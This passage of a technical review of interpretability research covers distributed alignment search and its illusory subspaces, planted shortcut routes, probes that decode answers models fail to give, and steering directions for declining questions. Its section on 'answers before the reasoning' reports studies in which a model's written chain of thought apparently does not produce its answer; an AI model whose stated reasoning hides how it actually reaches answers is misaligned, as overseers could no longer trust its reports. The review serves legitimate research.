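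It needs only two directions, one that separates male from female subjects and one that makes plural verbs more likely. Neither has to be disconnected or dormant. Suppose the two directions are at right angles, and the edit uses a vector of length 1 in their plane, at an angle θ to the first. A difference of Δ along the first direction then moves the state by Δ · sin θ · cos θ along the second, which is at most Δ/2. That may be too little to change the output, since ordinary DAS can't amplify it the way a more general linear map can.

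Sutter and colleagues prove that, with an invertible linear map, such a link always exists if

gap / spread > (max + s) / 2c

Here one group lies above c on the separating direction and the other lies below −c, and the output switches fully once the projection on the steering direction passes s or −s. "Max" is the largest absolute value of any state's projection on the steering direction. "Gap" is the smallest distance between any of these absolute values and s. "Spread" is the largest difference along the separating direction between two states in the same group.

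Swapping between groups changes the first projection by at least 2c, and the edit may have to move the second by as much as max + s, so the map needs to amplify changes by about (max + s) / 2c. It amplifies swaps within a group by the same factor. Those swaps should leave the output unchanged, so the condition requires the spread within a group to be small enough not to cross the gap. The team also proves a version for ordinary DAS, under stricter conditions.

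DAS followed by a linear map on two dimensions of the residual stream produced strong gender-to-number control in Pythia-1b. Ordinary DAS had a weaker effect. Editing the residual stream therefore does not rule out the problem.

Their second case could have misled a researcher. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and a published benchmark suggests it might keep track of whether to carry a one. If so, swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Ordinary DAS couldn't find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible version could. When the researchers erased the two directions from unedited runs, accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, about the same as when they erased random pairs of directions (99.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.13). They could also train the carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than ten,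 which carrying would never do.

The researchers acknowledge that self-repair might hide some of the damage from erasing the directions. Their second diagnostic doesn't rely on erasure. They moved prompts to every point of the learned plane and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs. In the two suspicious cases, the prompts formed two groups side by side in a region where the output didn't change, and the edit moved them out of that region at right angles to the line between the groups.

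### Planting a false route

There is no list of the routes a real model uses, so it is hard to tell how well any such check works. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added artificial routes to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The added units switch on only above a threshold that no benchmark prompt reaches, so they never affect the normal output. After an edit, the researchers can turn these units off to see whether the new answer depended on them.

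DAS used these routes readily. In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the planted route caused visibly abnormal activity in single neurons, 81 to 100 percent of successful DAS edits got more than half their margin from it. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen. So when a shortcut exists, a high DAS score is weak evidence about the model's own mechanism.

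An obvious check, measuring how far the edited state lies from naturally occurring states, failed. On the "he" or "she" task, edits that worked by the planted route were, if anything, closer to natural states than genuine edits were. Liu and Chen suggest that a shortcut lets small, ordinary-looking edits change the decision.

They did better by looking at what happens after the edit. For every later MLP neuron at the final position, they recorded the range of values it takes in ordinary runs with the same output. They then repeated the edited run with each neuron kept within its range and measured how much of the margin disappeared. They scored this test by how well it ranks false successes above genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed single neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and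 only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Also restricting combinations of neurons raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in some cases but not in others.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard edits relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring only about the crudest shortcuts, because the same check caught at most 2.6 percent of planted routes that used unusual combinations. The one exception was subject-verb agreement in Qwen, where about 30 percent of DAS's successes depended on abnormal activity when the researchers barred DAS from its first solution and from the direction in which the states vary most.

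Liu and Chen built the same idea into the search in GPT-2 by penalizing edits that led to unnatural activity in later layers. On the "he" or "she" task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on a visible planted route from nearly all to under 5 percent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent.

### Which controls help

The arithmetic and color studies both compare a learned subspace with a random one of the same size. This comparison shows that the learned directions work better than random ones, but not that the model normally uses them. The misleading direction in the toy network would easily pass the same test. It would also pass a test on new prompts, because it works for every input.

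A better baseline is to train the same kind of edit on a relation that the model can't have, such as gender to verb number, and see how high it scores. This resembles the random-label control for probes. Erasing the directions from unedited runs tests whether the model needs them, and comparing later activity in edited and ordinary runs tests whether the edit works the way the model normally does. These tests aren't necessary for claims that don't depend on the model using the directions, such as the claim that four directions are enough to control a color.

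Even an edit that works through the model's own computation may change something other than the variable it was meant to change. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, DAS found a subspace that perfectly controlled whether a network treated one word as implying another. But the subspace broke down into parts that represented the identities of the words, so swapping its contents replaced the words themselves, and the relation changed as a result.

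For Gemma's two-digit answers, the evidence against the storage claim doesn't depend on this dispute. The uncoupled directions distinguish between numbers even in unedited runs, so the state holds information about the answer outside the digits' readout subspace. The stronger claim, that Gemma normally uses those directions to write its second digit, is supported only if the swaps follow a route the model uses without edits.

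The support here is good but incomplete. The effect depends on the particular number and appears where attention first reads the edited layers. However, any edit that turned a 2 into a 7 would change the digit readout in roughly the natural way, so the high similarity in the last layer adds little. Juan and colleagues don't report erasing the uncoupled directions from an unedited run to see whether the second digit goes wrong. They also don't say how often swapping only the coupled part gives the donor's first digit followed by the base's second, the result we would expect if the uncoupled part normally supplies the second digit. Liu and Chen's test wouldn't settle this in its present form, because it covers MLP neurons at one position, and this effect travels to the next position through attention.

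## Hidden states that hold an answer the model does not give

Gemma's hidden state holds the second digit of a sum before the model writes the first, and the model writes that second digit one token later. In other cases, a probe can decode the right answer from a hidden state, but the model gives a wrong one. This can happen even when the probe and the unembedding read the same vector, because they project it onto different directions.

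### Two directions at an angle

Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and its last hidden state has two dimensions. The first coordinate is 2 for some nouns and −2 for others, whether they are singular or plural. The second is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. All four possible states have the same length, so we can ignore the final normalization. The readout direction for "are" over "is" is (1, 0.2).

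| Subject | State | Margin for "are" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (2, 1) | 2.2 | are |
| Plural | (−2, 1) | −1.8 | is (wrong) |
| Singular | (2, −1) | 1.8 | are (wrong) |
| Singular | (−2, −1) | −2.2 | is |

A probe for the subject's number would learn the direction (0, 1) and get all four right. The model gets two right, which is no better than chance. Its readout direction is 79 degrees from the probe's. A plural subject raises the margin by only 0.4, while a different noun can change it by 4.

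The model's accuracy depends on how much the first coordinate varies as well as on the angle. If that coordinate varied only between −0.1 and 0.1, the same readout direction would always give the right answer.

A constant preference can also hide the answer. If the first coordinate were always 3, the margin would be 3.2 for plural subjects and 2.8 for singular ones, and the model would always write "are". Subtracting 3 from every margin would correct every mistake. In the table, however, subtracting a constant gets at most three of the four states right, so getting all four right requires a different readout direction or different hidden states.

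### A readout that is still learning

The unembedding starts out random, like the rest of the network, so training has to align the two directions. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this process in Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI with 154 published checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) per model. They used 320 prompts like the one about the keys. At 32 checkpoints, they trained a probe on the last normalized hidden state and tested it on nouns that were not in its training data.

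In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was nearly perfect by step 512, less than half a percent of the way through training, while the model still chose between "are" and "is" at chance. A slightly different probe rose from 60 percent before training to 93 percent at that step, and from 45 to 97 percent in Pythia-1B, so most of this information came from training. By step 2000, both models chose the right verb every time. The gap may have been brief, since the models had already improved by step 1000, the next checkpoint in that comparison. When the choice was between "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model's answers improved together.

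Between two checkpoints, a token's logit can change because the hidden state h changes, because the token's readout row w changes, or because both do:

change in logit = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

To isolate the effect of the readout, the team multiplied the hidden states from one checkpoint by the unembedding from another. With the hidden states from step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, none of the unembeddings from other intermediate checkpoints did better than chance on the verbs. Switching to a later unembedding from that set would therefore not have been enough without a change in the hidden states.

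At step 1000, Pythia-1B's own readout gave the right verb for 80.0 percent of the prompts. Applying the final checkpoint's readout to the same hidden states raised this to 92.5 percent. Part of the difference between two checkpoints could be a rotation of the residual stream, which doesn't affect a model's behavior. He and colleagues therefore rotated the final unembedding to match the step-1000 one as closely as possible over the whole vocabulary, and accuracy fell to 56.6 percent.

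The final readout's gain depended on the direction of the difference between its rows for "are" and "is" in the original coordinates. If the gain had come from how the rows were arranged relative to each other, it should have survived the rotation, and it did not. The step-1000 states already separated singular from plural subjects along that direction, so the swap still supports the claim that the information was available. But it doesn't show that the final readout decodes early states better in general.

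On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing the step-256 unembedding with the one from step 1000 lowered the average loss for hidden states from step 256 by 1.50 nats. But only about 2 percent of the tokens were English, and Pythia learned mostly from English. On the English text, the best swap lowered the loss by 0.05 nats, and the step-1000 unembedding raised it.

The verb choice depends on a small part of the readout. The team fitted a sparse dictionary to the unembedding's rows at all 32 checkpoints, so that each row is approximately a sum of a few hundred features, out of 24,576 learned directions. They used it to rebuild the final readout and applied that to the step-1000 states:

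| Features in the rebuilt readout | Right verb |
|---|---|
| All | 90.0% |
| All except the eight that contributed most to the margin | 48.7% |
| Only those eight | 93.8% |
| All except eight random features with similar properties | 93.1% |

The eight features were chosen on half of the prompts and tested on the other half. Every prompt has the same two possible answers, so the features account for one row difference and may not work for other verbs. Removing the eight directions from the hidden states also reduced the accuracy of the model's own step-1000 readout from 78.1 percent to chance, although the directions made up at most 1 percent of the states' length.

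If a slow readout causes the gap, a faster one should close it sooner. The team trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the unembedding's learning rate, which sets the size of its training updates. The task was to predict which of four groups, ranging from common to rarer tokens, the next token came from. The slower the readout learned, the larger the early gap between the probe's predictions and the model's. The gap closed by step 1024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2048 at a quarter of the normal rate. With the slowest readout, states from step 256 worked best with the unembedding from step 512, and this advantage remained after a rotation.

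This is the best evidence that the readout's own learning can limit what a model expresses. But it comes from one run per setting, and the unembedding contains about 42 percent of these models' parameters, compared with 10 percent in Pythia-1B. Changing the unembedding's learning rate also changes how the other layers learn. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other, so the faster-learning readout mainly affected the early part of training.

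The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is largest early in training, and for simple agreement it later disappears. But when the fully trained Pythia-1B had to continue sentences like "The author that admires the senators" with "likes" or "like", it was right only 79 percent of the time, while the probe was right 100 percent of the time, up from 56 percent before training. Because this gap lasts to the end of training, a readout that hasn't had time to learn can't explain it.

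### Gaps in finished models

Peng and Nuchged measured the gap in five speech models, which take a recording as well as text. The models labelled clips of acted speech as happy, sad, angry or neutral. The clips came from two collections, CREMA-D with 91 speakers and VESUS with 10, which gave ten combinations of model and collection. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of two classifiers, tested on speakers left out of the training data. One classifier used only the differences between the four options' logits, and the other was a probe on the whole hidden state at the same position.

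| | Model's answer | Classifier on option logits | Probe on hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten combinations | 47.4% | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

The classifier on the logits can correct a constant preference for one option, as subtracting 3 did in the toy example. It can also reweight the differences between the logits, but it can't use any part of the hidden state that is orthogonal to the readout subspace. For Qwen2-Audio, the classifier could recover most of the missing accuracy from the logits. For Phi-4-MM, the logits contained little information about the emotion, although the hidden state contained a lot.

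A correction that needs no labels recovered part of the loss. For each option, the researchers averaged the model's probability across all the clips, then lowered the logits of the options the model favored. This improved the models' answers by 1 to 14 percentage points in all ten combinations. The correction assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, which was nearly true of these clips.

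The probe has thousands of inputs and the logit classifier only three, which could give the probe an advantage, so the team also compared three-dimensional subspaces at an earlier layer. They used emotion labels to choose three directions orthogonal to all four options' readout rows. In Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, a classifier restricted to these directions identified the emotion of new speakers 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.2 percent for the readout subspace. This is evidence against the storage claim because information about the right answer lies outside the readout subspace, although the comparison isn't fair, since the labels helped select only the orthogonal subspace.

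Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested nine models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 yes/no questions about cause and effect from the CLADDER benchmark. The prompts contradict common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models gave the answer the prompt supports on only 35 to 53 percent of these questions. But a probe of their intermediate layers, trained on items that agree with common sense, scored at least 96.9 percent. The logit lens did little better than chance on the same layers.

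The third task is geometric. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight models technical drawings as text, listing lines, circles and other elements with their coordinates. The models had to choose which of eight labels, such as "Parallel", "Tangent" and "NoConstraint", described the relation between two elements. The researchers scored the answers by macro-F1, the average of each label's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Chance is 0.125 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.03 and 0.34, while probes on their hidden states scored between 0.68 and 0.73.

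Some models' answers hardly depended on the drawing. Mistral-7B, for example, chose "Coincident" 99.8 percent of the time. Correcting for such biases raised the models' scores to between 0.14 and 0.38, still far below the probes' scores.

Gaps like these have two main explanations. The model may have computed the answer, but its readout fails to convert it into the right token. Or the hidden state may only contain information from which a probe can compute the answer, while the model doesn't use that information. To tell these apart, we need to know how much of the computation happens in the probe, and whether changing the part of the hidden state that the probe reads changes the model's answer.

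### How much the probe works out by itself

On the drawings, probes on randomly initialized models scored between 0.48 and 0.55, and pretraining added about 0.2. But decision trees that used only the drawing's numbers scored 0.70, about as well as the probes on pretrained models. The relation can be computed from the input, so a high probe score doesn't show that the model computed it.

On another task, classifying whole drawings as having too few, enough or too many constraints, pretraining raised probe scores by only 0.04 to 0.05. Probes on the random networks already scored about 0.68, where chance is 0.33.

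Pythia shows the same problem with numbers. When asked which of two numbers is greater, the fully trained Pythia-6.9B chose correctly 63 percent of the time, while a probe was almost always right. However, a probe had already scored 86 percent before the model was trained. He et al. suggest that the probe learned each number's value from its identity, since the same numbers appeared in the training and test pairs. This would mean that the probe was doing the comparison.

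In the speech models, a probe could rely on simple properties of the sound. When Peng and Nuchged removed from the three chosen directions everything that 20 acoustic measurements could predict, their classifiers' accuracy fell but stayed above chance, at 35 to 75 percent. Making all the clips equally loud changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points. So these directions contain information beyond the measured properties, though other features of the sound could still explain some of it.

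The causal questions have a more serious problem. Each question has a partner that asks about the reverse direction, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is partly confounded with the question's format. Some reported scores, such as 99.4 percent, are impossible with 80 prompts but match 159 out of 160, so the probe's test seems to have included both versions of each question. An appendix also describes a probe for "direction", trained on 80 forward and 80 reversed questions. Such a probe could succeed by recognizing how the question is worded, even if the model hadn't worked out what the story implies, so its accuracy may not measure the same thing as the model's.

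Probes trained on one wording of the questions averaged only 67 percent on the others. The researchers also built a stricter test that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On that test, Qwen2.5-14B and its probe were both always right, so the best-controlled items show no gap between the probe's answers and the model's for Qwen2.5-14B.

### Editing what the probe found

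Peng and Nuchged tested whether the speech models use the information outside the readout subspace. They paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions, then replaced part of one recording's hidden state with the same part of the other's. Replacing the part in the span of the four options' rows changed the answer 2 to 36 percentage points more often than replacing a random part. Replacing the part along four directions outside that span, chosen for their information about emotion, changed the answer at most 2.1 points more often than replacing a random part. This second edit made the model name the other recording's emotion significantly more often in only one of the ten combinations.

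At face value, this suggests that the models hardly use what the probe finds, but the choice of layer probably weakens this evidence. The researchers made these edits where the logit lens was most accurate, which is usually late in the network, where few layers remain to carry a change orthogonal to the options' rows into the readout subspace.

They repeated the edits at eight layers for one combination, Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D. Editing the directions outside the readout span had its strongest effect at layer 20, where it matched the effect of editing the readout span. This edit moved the option logits toward the other recording's emotion by 0.19 on average, usually too little to change the answer. So the model uses some of the information in these directions, but only weakly, and we don't know whether the other four models do too.

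Ding and Zhang made three kinds of edit to Qwen2.5-7B at layer 27 of 28. They first found the main direction along which the hidden states of paired prompts differed. Removing it made the model's next-token predictions for the two prompts nearly the same, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them by 96 percent. Removing a direction derived from nonsense prompts reduced the divergence by 32 percent, and removing a random direction had almost no effect. The main direction clearly affects the output, but this result doesn't tell us whether it carries the right answer. It captures much of what distinguishes the paired states, so removing it so close to the model's final layer was likely to bring their predictions together.

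Moving the state along the direction had no clear effect. The researchers set the state's projection onto the direction to values typical of commonsense questions, or up to two standard deviations higher, and accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points. They consider differences below about ten points too small to resolve with 80 questions. Accuracy is also a poor measure of this edit because the right answer is "Yes" for 47.5 percent of the questions, so an edit that turned every answer into "Yes" would still leave accuracy close to one half.

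Finally, they replaced the whole state with one from a matching commonsense question. This corrected 57 percent of 42 wrong answers, more than a random state did. However, any switch between "Yes" and "No" corrects a wrong answer, and the new state carries information from the other prompt. The experiment confirms that the state near the end largely determines the answer, but not that the original state contained the correct answer.

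Liang and colleagues tried to steer three models' answers about the drawings from "NoConstraint" to "Parallel". They added the difference between the average states for the two relations to the states of both elements. At the highest strength, the answer changed to "Parallel" in 0 to 7 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 8.2 percent for random directions. This is weak evidence that the models don't use the information, because a difference of averages can fail to change the answer when other directions succeed, as it did in the color experiments by Steele and colleagues.

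The position of the edit also matters, because the probes for the drawings read the states at the positions of the two elements, while the model writes its answer at the end of the prompt. The gap could therefore arise before the readout, if attention never carries the relation to that position. Liang and colleagues also restored damaged states, which often brought back the probe's original prediction, but this doesn't show that the model's answer depends on those states.

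### Unread or unused

The evidence that the readout fails to use available information is strongest for Pythia early in training. The probe and the unembedding read the same vector, the probe did much worse before training, and in small models, changing how fast the readout learns changed how long a similar gap lasted. The improvement from the label-free correction is evidence that part of the loss in the speech models has the same cause. The correction adds no information about any recording, so the improvement must come from information already in the logits.

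Asking a question differently can also show that a model can do more than its answers suggest. On the stories that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B was right 26 percent of the time when Ding and Zhang asked whether one thing caused another. When they asked it to choose between two arrows labeled A and B, it picked the right direction 99 percent of the time. This result doesn't depend on a probe. But the second prompt produces different hidden states, so the answer may not have been in the hidden states after the original question.

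Fine-tuning gives a similarly mixed result. Liang and colleagues trained three models on 400 examples of relations between elements, which raised their scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. Decision trees trained on the same examples scored at most 0.48, so pretraining must have given the models something useful for the task. But fine-tuning changed weights throughout the network, so it may have taught the models to compute the relation rather than to report one they had already computed.

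The strongest evidence that probes find information the model doesn't use comes from the speech models, where the edits had little effect on the answer. In the number comparisons, the probe more likely computed the answer itself. I think the drawings fall somewhere in between, because pretraining makes the relations easier to decode, but nobody has shown that the models compute them before fine-tuning. The causal questions can't help us choose between the two explanations until someone scores a probe and the model on the same label.

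Information that has no effect on the current answer may still be useful later, as Gemma's second digit is. The experiments that edited the speech models checked only which emotion the model named, so they would not show whether it also uses that information in a longer reply, for instance to choose a sympathetic tone.

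## Forecasting a whole response from the hidden state

People who want to predict what a model will say often care about decisions that take many tokens to carry out, such as declining to answer a question, keeping to an earlier opinion, or reaching a "yes" or "no" after a page of reasoning. Similarly, a speech model can name an emotion with one token, but it needs a whole reply to sound sympathetic.

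### No row for declining

The unembedding has one row for each token but no row for declining to answer. Suppose that after each of two prompts, a model opens with "I" 60 percent of the time and "The" 40 percent. After the first prompt, "I" leads to "I don't know" in 80 percent of cases, and "The" leads to "The records don't say" in 10 percent, so the probability of declining is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. After the second prompt, "I" usually leads to "I believe it was" and only leads to "I don't know" in 10 percent of cases. If "The" still leads to declining in 10 percent, the probability of declining is 0.10. The first-token logits can be identical after both prompts, so we can't use them to predict which one the model is more likely to decline.

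The probability of declining, like that of any answer of several tokens, depends on hidden states that the model hasn't computed yet. The state at the end of the prompt may still differ between the two prompts along directions that don't affect the first token, as Gemma's did for the second digit of a sum. A probe could then use that difference to predict whether the model will decline, even if the first-token logits can't.

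A final "yes" or "no" has its own row in the unembedding matrix, but the model will multiply that row by a hidden state it computes after the reasoning. At the end of the prompt, the readout direction for "yes" over "no" shows only which of those two words is more likely to come next, and the next word will probably be neither of them, but something like "First" or "Let's".

Exact wording is hard to predict far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict later tokens, and by eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) looks for general properties of a response, such as its length, in the prompt's hidden states. Such a property may be predictable even when the exact words aren't, because many wordings share it.

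### Opening words and average states

The unembedding has no row for the decision, so researchers use one of two substitutes. One is an opening-word contrast, which is the average unembedding row of words that typically open one kind of response minus the average row of words that open the other. If we ignore the normalization's gain, a state's projection on this direction is proportional to the difference between the two sets' average logits.

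The difference between the two sets' average logits isn't the log-odds that the response opens with a word from one set rather than the other. If one set's words have logits of 6 and −4 and the other's have 2 and 2, the averages are 1 and 2, which favors the second set. But the response is about 27 times as likely to open with a word from the first set, because nearly all of that set's probability comes from the word with a logit of 6.

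The other substitute is the difference between two groups' average hidden states, known as a difference of means. It needs no word list, but it picks up anything that differs between the groups, including how the prompts are worded.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared the two, mainly in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One behavior they tested was output format. When asked for JSON, a data format that opens with a brace, the model always put a line of three backticks first. The researchers subtracted the row for the backticks from the row for the brace. Adding the resulting direction in layers 20 to 25 of 26 removed the backticks every time, while none of 100 random directions did. Projecting the state on the same direction also separated runs with backticks from runs without. The method clearly succeeded here, but the decision was between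 two first tokens, which is the case the margin formula covers. A difference of means for the same behavior was nearly orthogonal to this direction.

The other behavior takes more than one token. The model answered questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and made up an answer about 70 percent of the time. A linear probe separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things perfectly, from layer 5 onward. The team then built three directions:

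| Direction | Built from |
|---|---|
| Doubt | "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This" minus "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1" |
| Declining | "No", "cannot", "doesn't", "I" minus "The", "Yes", "is", "It" |
| Difference of means | States for invented things minus states for real ones |

The doubt direction and the difference of means both separated invented things from real ones almost perfectly, although their cosine similarity was only 0.11. Adding the doubt direction reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent without making the model decline any of 50 questions about real things. Adding the difference of means instead made the model decline less often.

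The doubt and declining directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Galeone and colleagues treat this small value as a stable property of language models, because it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and was the same before and after instruction tuning. The word lists suggest a simpler explanation. "I" is on the positive side of both lists and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the rows had equal length and were orthogonal, this overlap alone would give

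cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

Real rows are neither, so this is only a rough estimate, but the same lists would produce a small positive value in almost any model. The researchers conclude that the cosine doesn't predict how well a behavior can be steered.

They also tried a mixture, turning the doubt direction 15 degrees toward the declining one. On new questions with obviously invented names, the share the model declined rose from 40 to 73 percent. On questions with plausible inventions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", it rose from 13 to 60 percent. The model wrongly declined one of 55 questions about real things. But the team didn't test the doubt direction alone on these questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented things, the model declined 80 to 90 percent of the time with every mixture from pure doubt to pure declining, compared with 60 percent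 without an edit. The mixture clearly changes the model's behavior, but there is no good evidence that the 15-degree turn helps.

The bigger problem for forecasting is that the probe's labels recorded whether the thing in the question was real, not whether the model declined to answer. Llama-3.2-1B declined every question about something invented, while Gemma declined about 30 percent of them, so knowing that the thing is invented isn't enough to forecast a model's response. To predict responses, a probe needs labels taken from the model's own responses.

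### The best detector is seldom the best lever

Even with the right labels, the direction that best predicts a behavior may not be the one that best changes it. Suppose the means of two groups of states differ by (1, 1), and within each group the two coordinates are independent, with variances of 1 and 9. The best linear detector divides each coordinate's difference by its variance, giving (1, 0.11), so the noisier second coordinate gets little weight. But if later layers respond equally to both coordinates, a step along (1, 1) has about 28 percent more effect than an equally long step along the detector's direction, which is 39 degrees away.

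Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two kinds. With Δ as the difference of means and Σ as the covariance within the groups, each direction is proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

A small λ gives a direction that is strongly adjusted for noise, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. The researchers used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

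In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected best was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. Galeone and colleagues' difference of means still steered badly, perhaps because their two groups differed in whether the thing existed, and the model made up answers for most of the invented things.

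### Answers before the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. If a hidden state from before the reasoning predicts the answer, the reasoning may not produce the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this in five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question, such as whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence about sports.

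The researchers took the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning. They computed the difference between the mean hidden states for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no", and tested this direction on new questions. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance. In separate tests, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer, and counted how often the answer changed. The table gives the range over the five models.

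| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the probe seems to track the model's answer, not just the correct one. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right only 67 percent of the time, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that tracked only the correct answer would have scored much lower, assuming most of the other 33 percent were wrong answers rather than unreadable ones.

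Cox and colleagues call these answers "pre-committed", which is too strong for the questions about anachronisms. The probe predicted those answers almost perfectly, but misleading reasoning changed more than half of them in every model. The probe predicts the answer the model gives after its usual reasoning, and different reasoning can still change that answer.

The researchers suggest that the probes are weaker on logical deduction because models work out the answer during the reasoning. The ellipsis test results don't fit this explanation well, because at least 80 percent of answers stayed the same without any reasoning. That test used only questions the model had first answered correctly, so it may overstate how stable the answers are. Still, a model's immediate answer might predict its final answer better than the probe does, and it is an obvious baseline for any such probe.

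To test for a causal effect, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the state at every token after the prompt. This flipped answers more often than adding random directions of the same length that were orthogonal to the probe's. The contrast was clearest in the two largest models, where random directions had the least effect. In general, adding random directions at high strength flipped about half the answers, as random guessing between two options would.

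The researchers acknowledge that the edit may have acted partly on the answer tokens, because it continued while the model wrote its final answer. They point out that the reasoning changed too. In one response, the edited model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew its conclusion from that. But when another model classified a sample of 200 flipped responses, it found that 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. In many cases, the edit seems to have damaged the reasoning rather than redirected it.

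The results were weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe's forecasts reached an AUC above 0.9 only on anachronisms. Even there, steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect, so there was no sign that this direction controlled the answer.

On some tasks, there may be nothing to forecast before the reasoning starts. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers, and it solved 98.7 percent of them by reasoning. At the end of the prompt, a probe identified the final answer 17.8 percent of the time, no better than chance. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe trained to identify the next candidate named was right 96.6 percent of the time, while one trained to identify the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, against 18.6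 percent by chance. A probe that finds a candidate in the middle of the reasoning may therefore be detecting the candidate the model is about to name rather than its final answer.

In Qwen3-8B on exam questions, by contrast, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so it isn't clear what caused the opposite results. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers before they reason, but these results suggest that whether they do depends on the task.

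Asking a model for its answer at several points in its reasoning is another way to find out when it settles on one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed once its answer is correct and stays correct at every later point. On the calculations it studied, this usually happened only near the end of the reasoning. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead measures when the model's probabilities for the possible answers stabilize, whether or not the answer is right. That definition suits forecasting better, because a forecast should also cover wrong answers.

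### When the passage doesn't contain the answer

Lavi, Milo and Geva combined the two substitutes in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025). They gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B passages with questions, half of which the passage couldn't answer, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" in those cases. They computed a difference of means between unanswerable and answerable questions at many layers and positions, then chose the one that most increased the log-odds of "un", the first token of "unanswerable".

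When the researchers tested a direction on the dataset it came from, its average F1 score was 84 percent for Llama and 82 percent for Gemma, a few points below a trained classifier. On other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by 7.4 percent on average, compared with 30.2 percent for the classifier.

The direction transferred better than its cutoff. With Llama, a direction and cutoff from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, correctly classified 98 percent of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, where questions require several steps, but only 16 percent of the answerable ones. Nearly all the MuSiQue questions scored above the cutoff. A new cutoff, which required labeled examples from MuSiQue, brought both figures to about 77 percent.

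Adding the direction at a high strength made the models decline 97 percent of the unanswerable questions and 95 percent of the answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced these rates to 19 and 2 percent. The direction strongly affects whether the models decline, but adding or subtracting it doesn't make them better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Lavi and colleagues don't report the same edit with random directions, though these would be unlikely to produce such a consistent change both ways.

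An edit also makes a model decline some questions more readily than others. Sadeghi and Becker pushed their three models toward "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. The share of questions a model declined rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where it had given a wrong answer that it rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept repeating the same wrong answer. An average success rate would obscure this difference, which matters because users would most want to prevent the confident errors.

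### How many directions?

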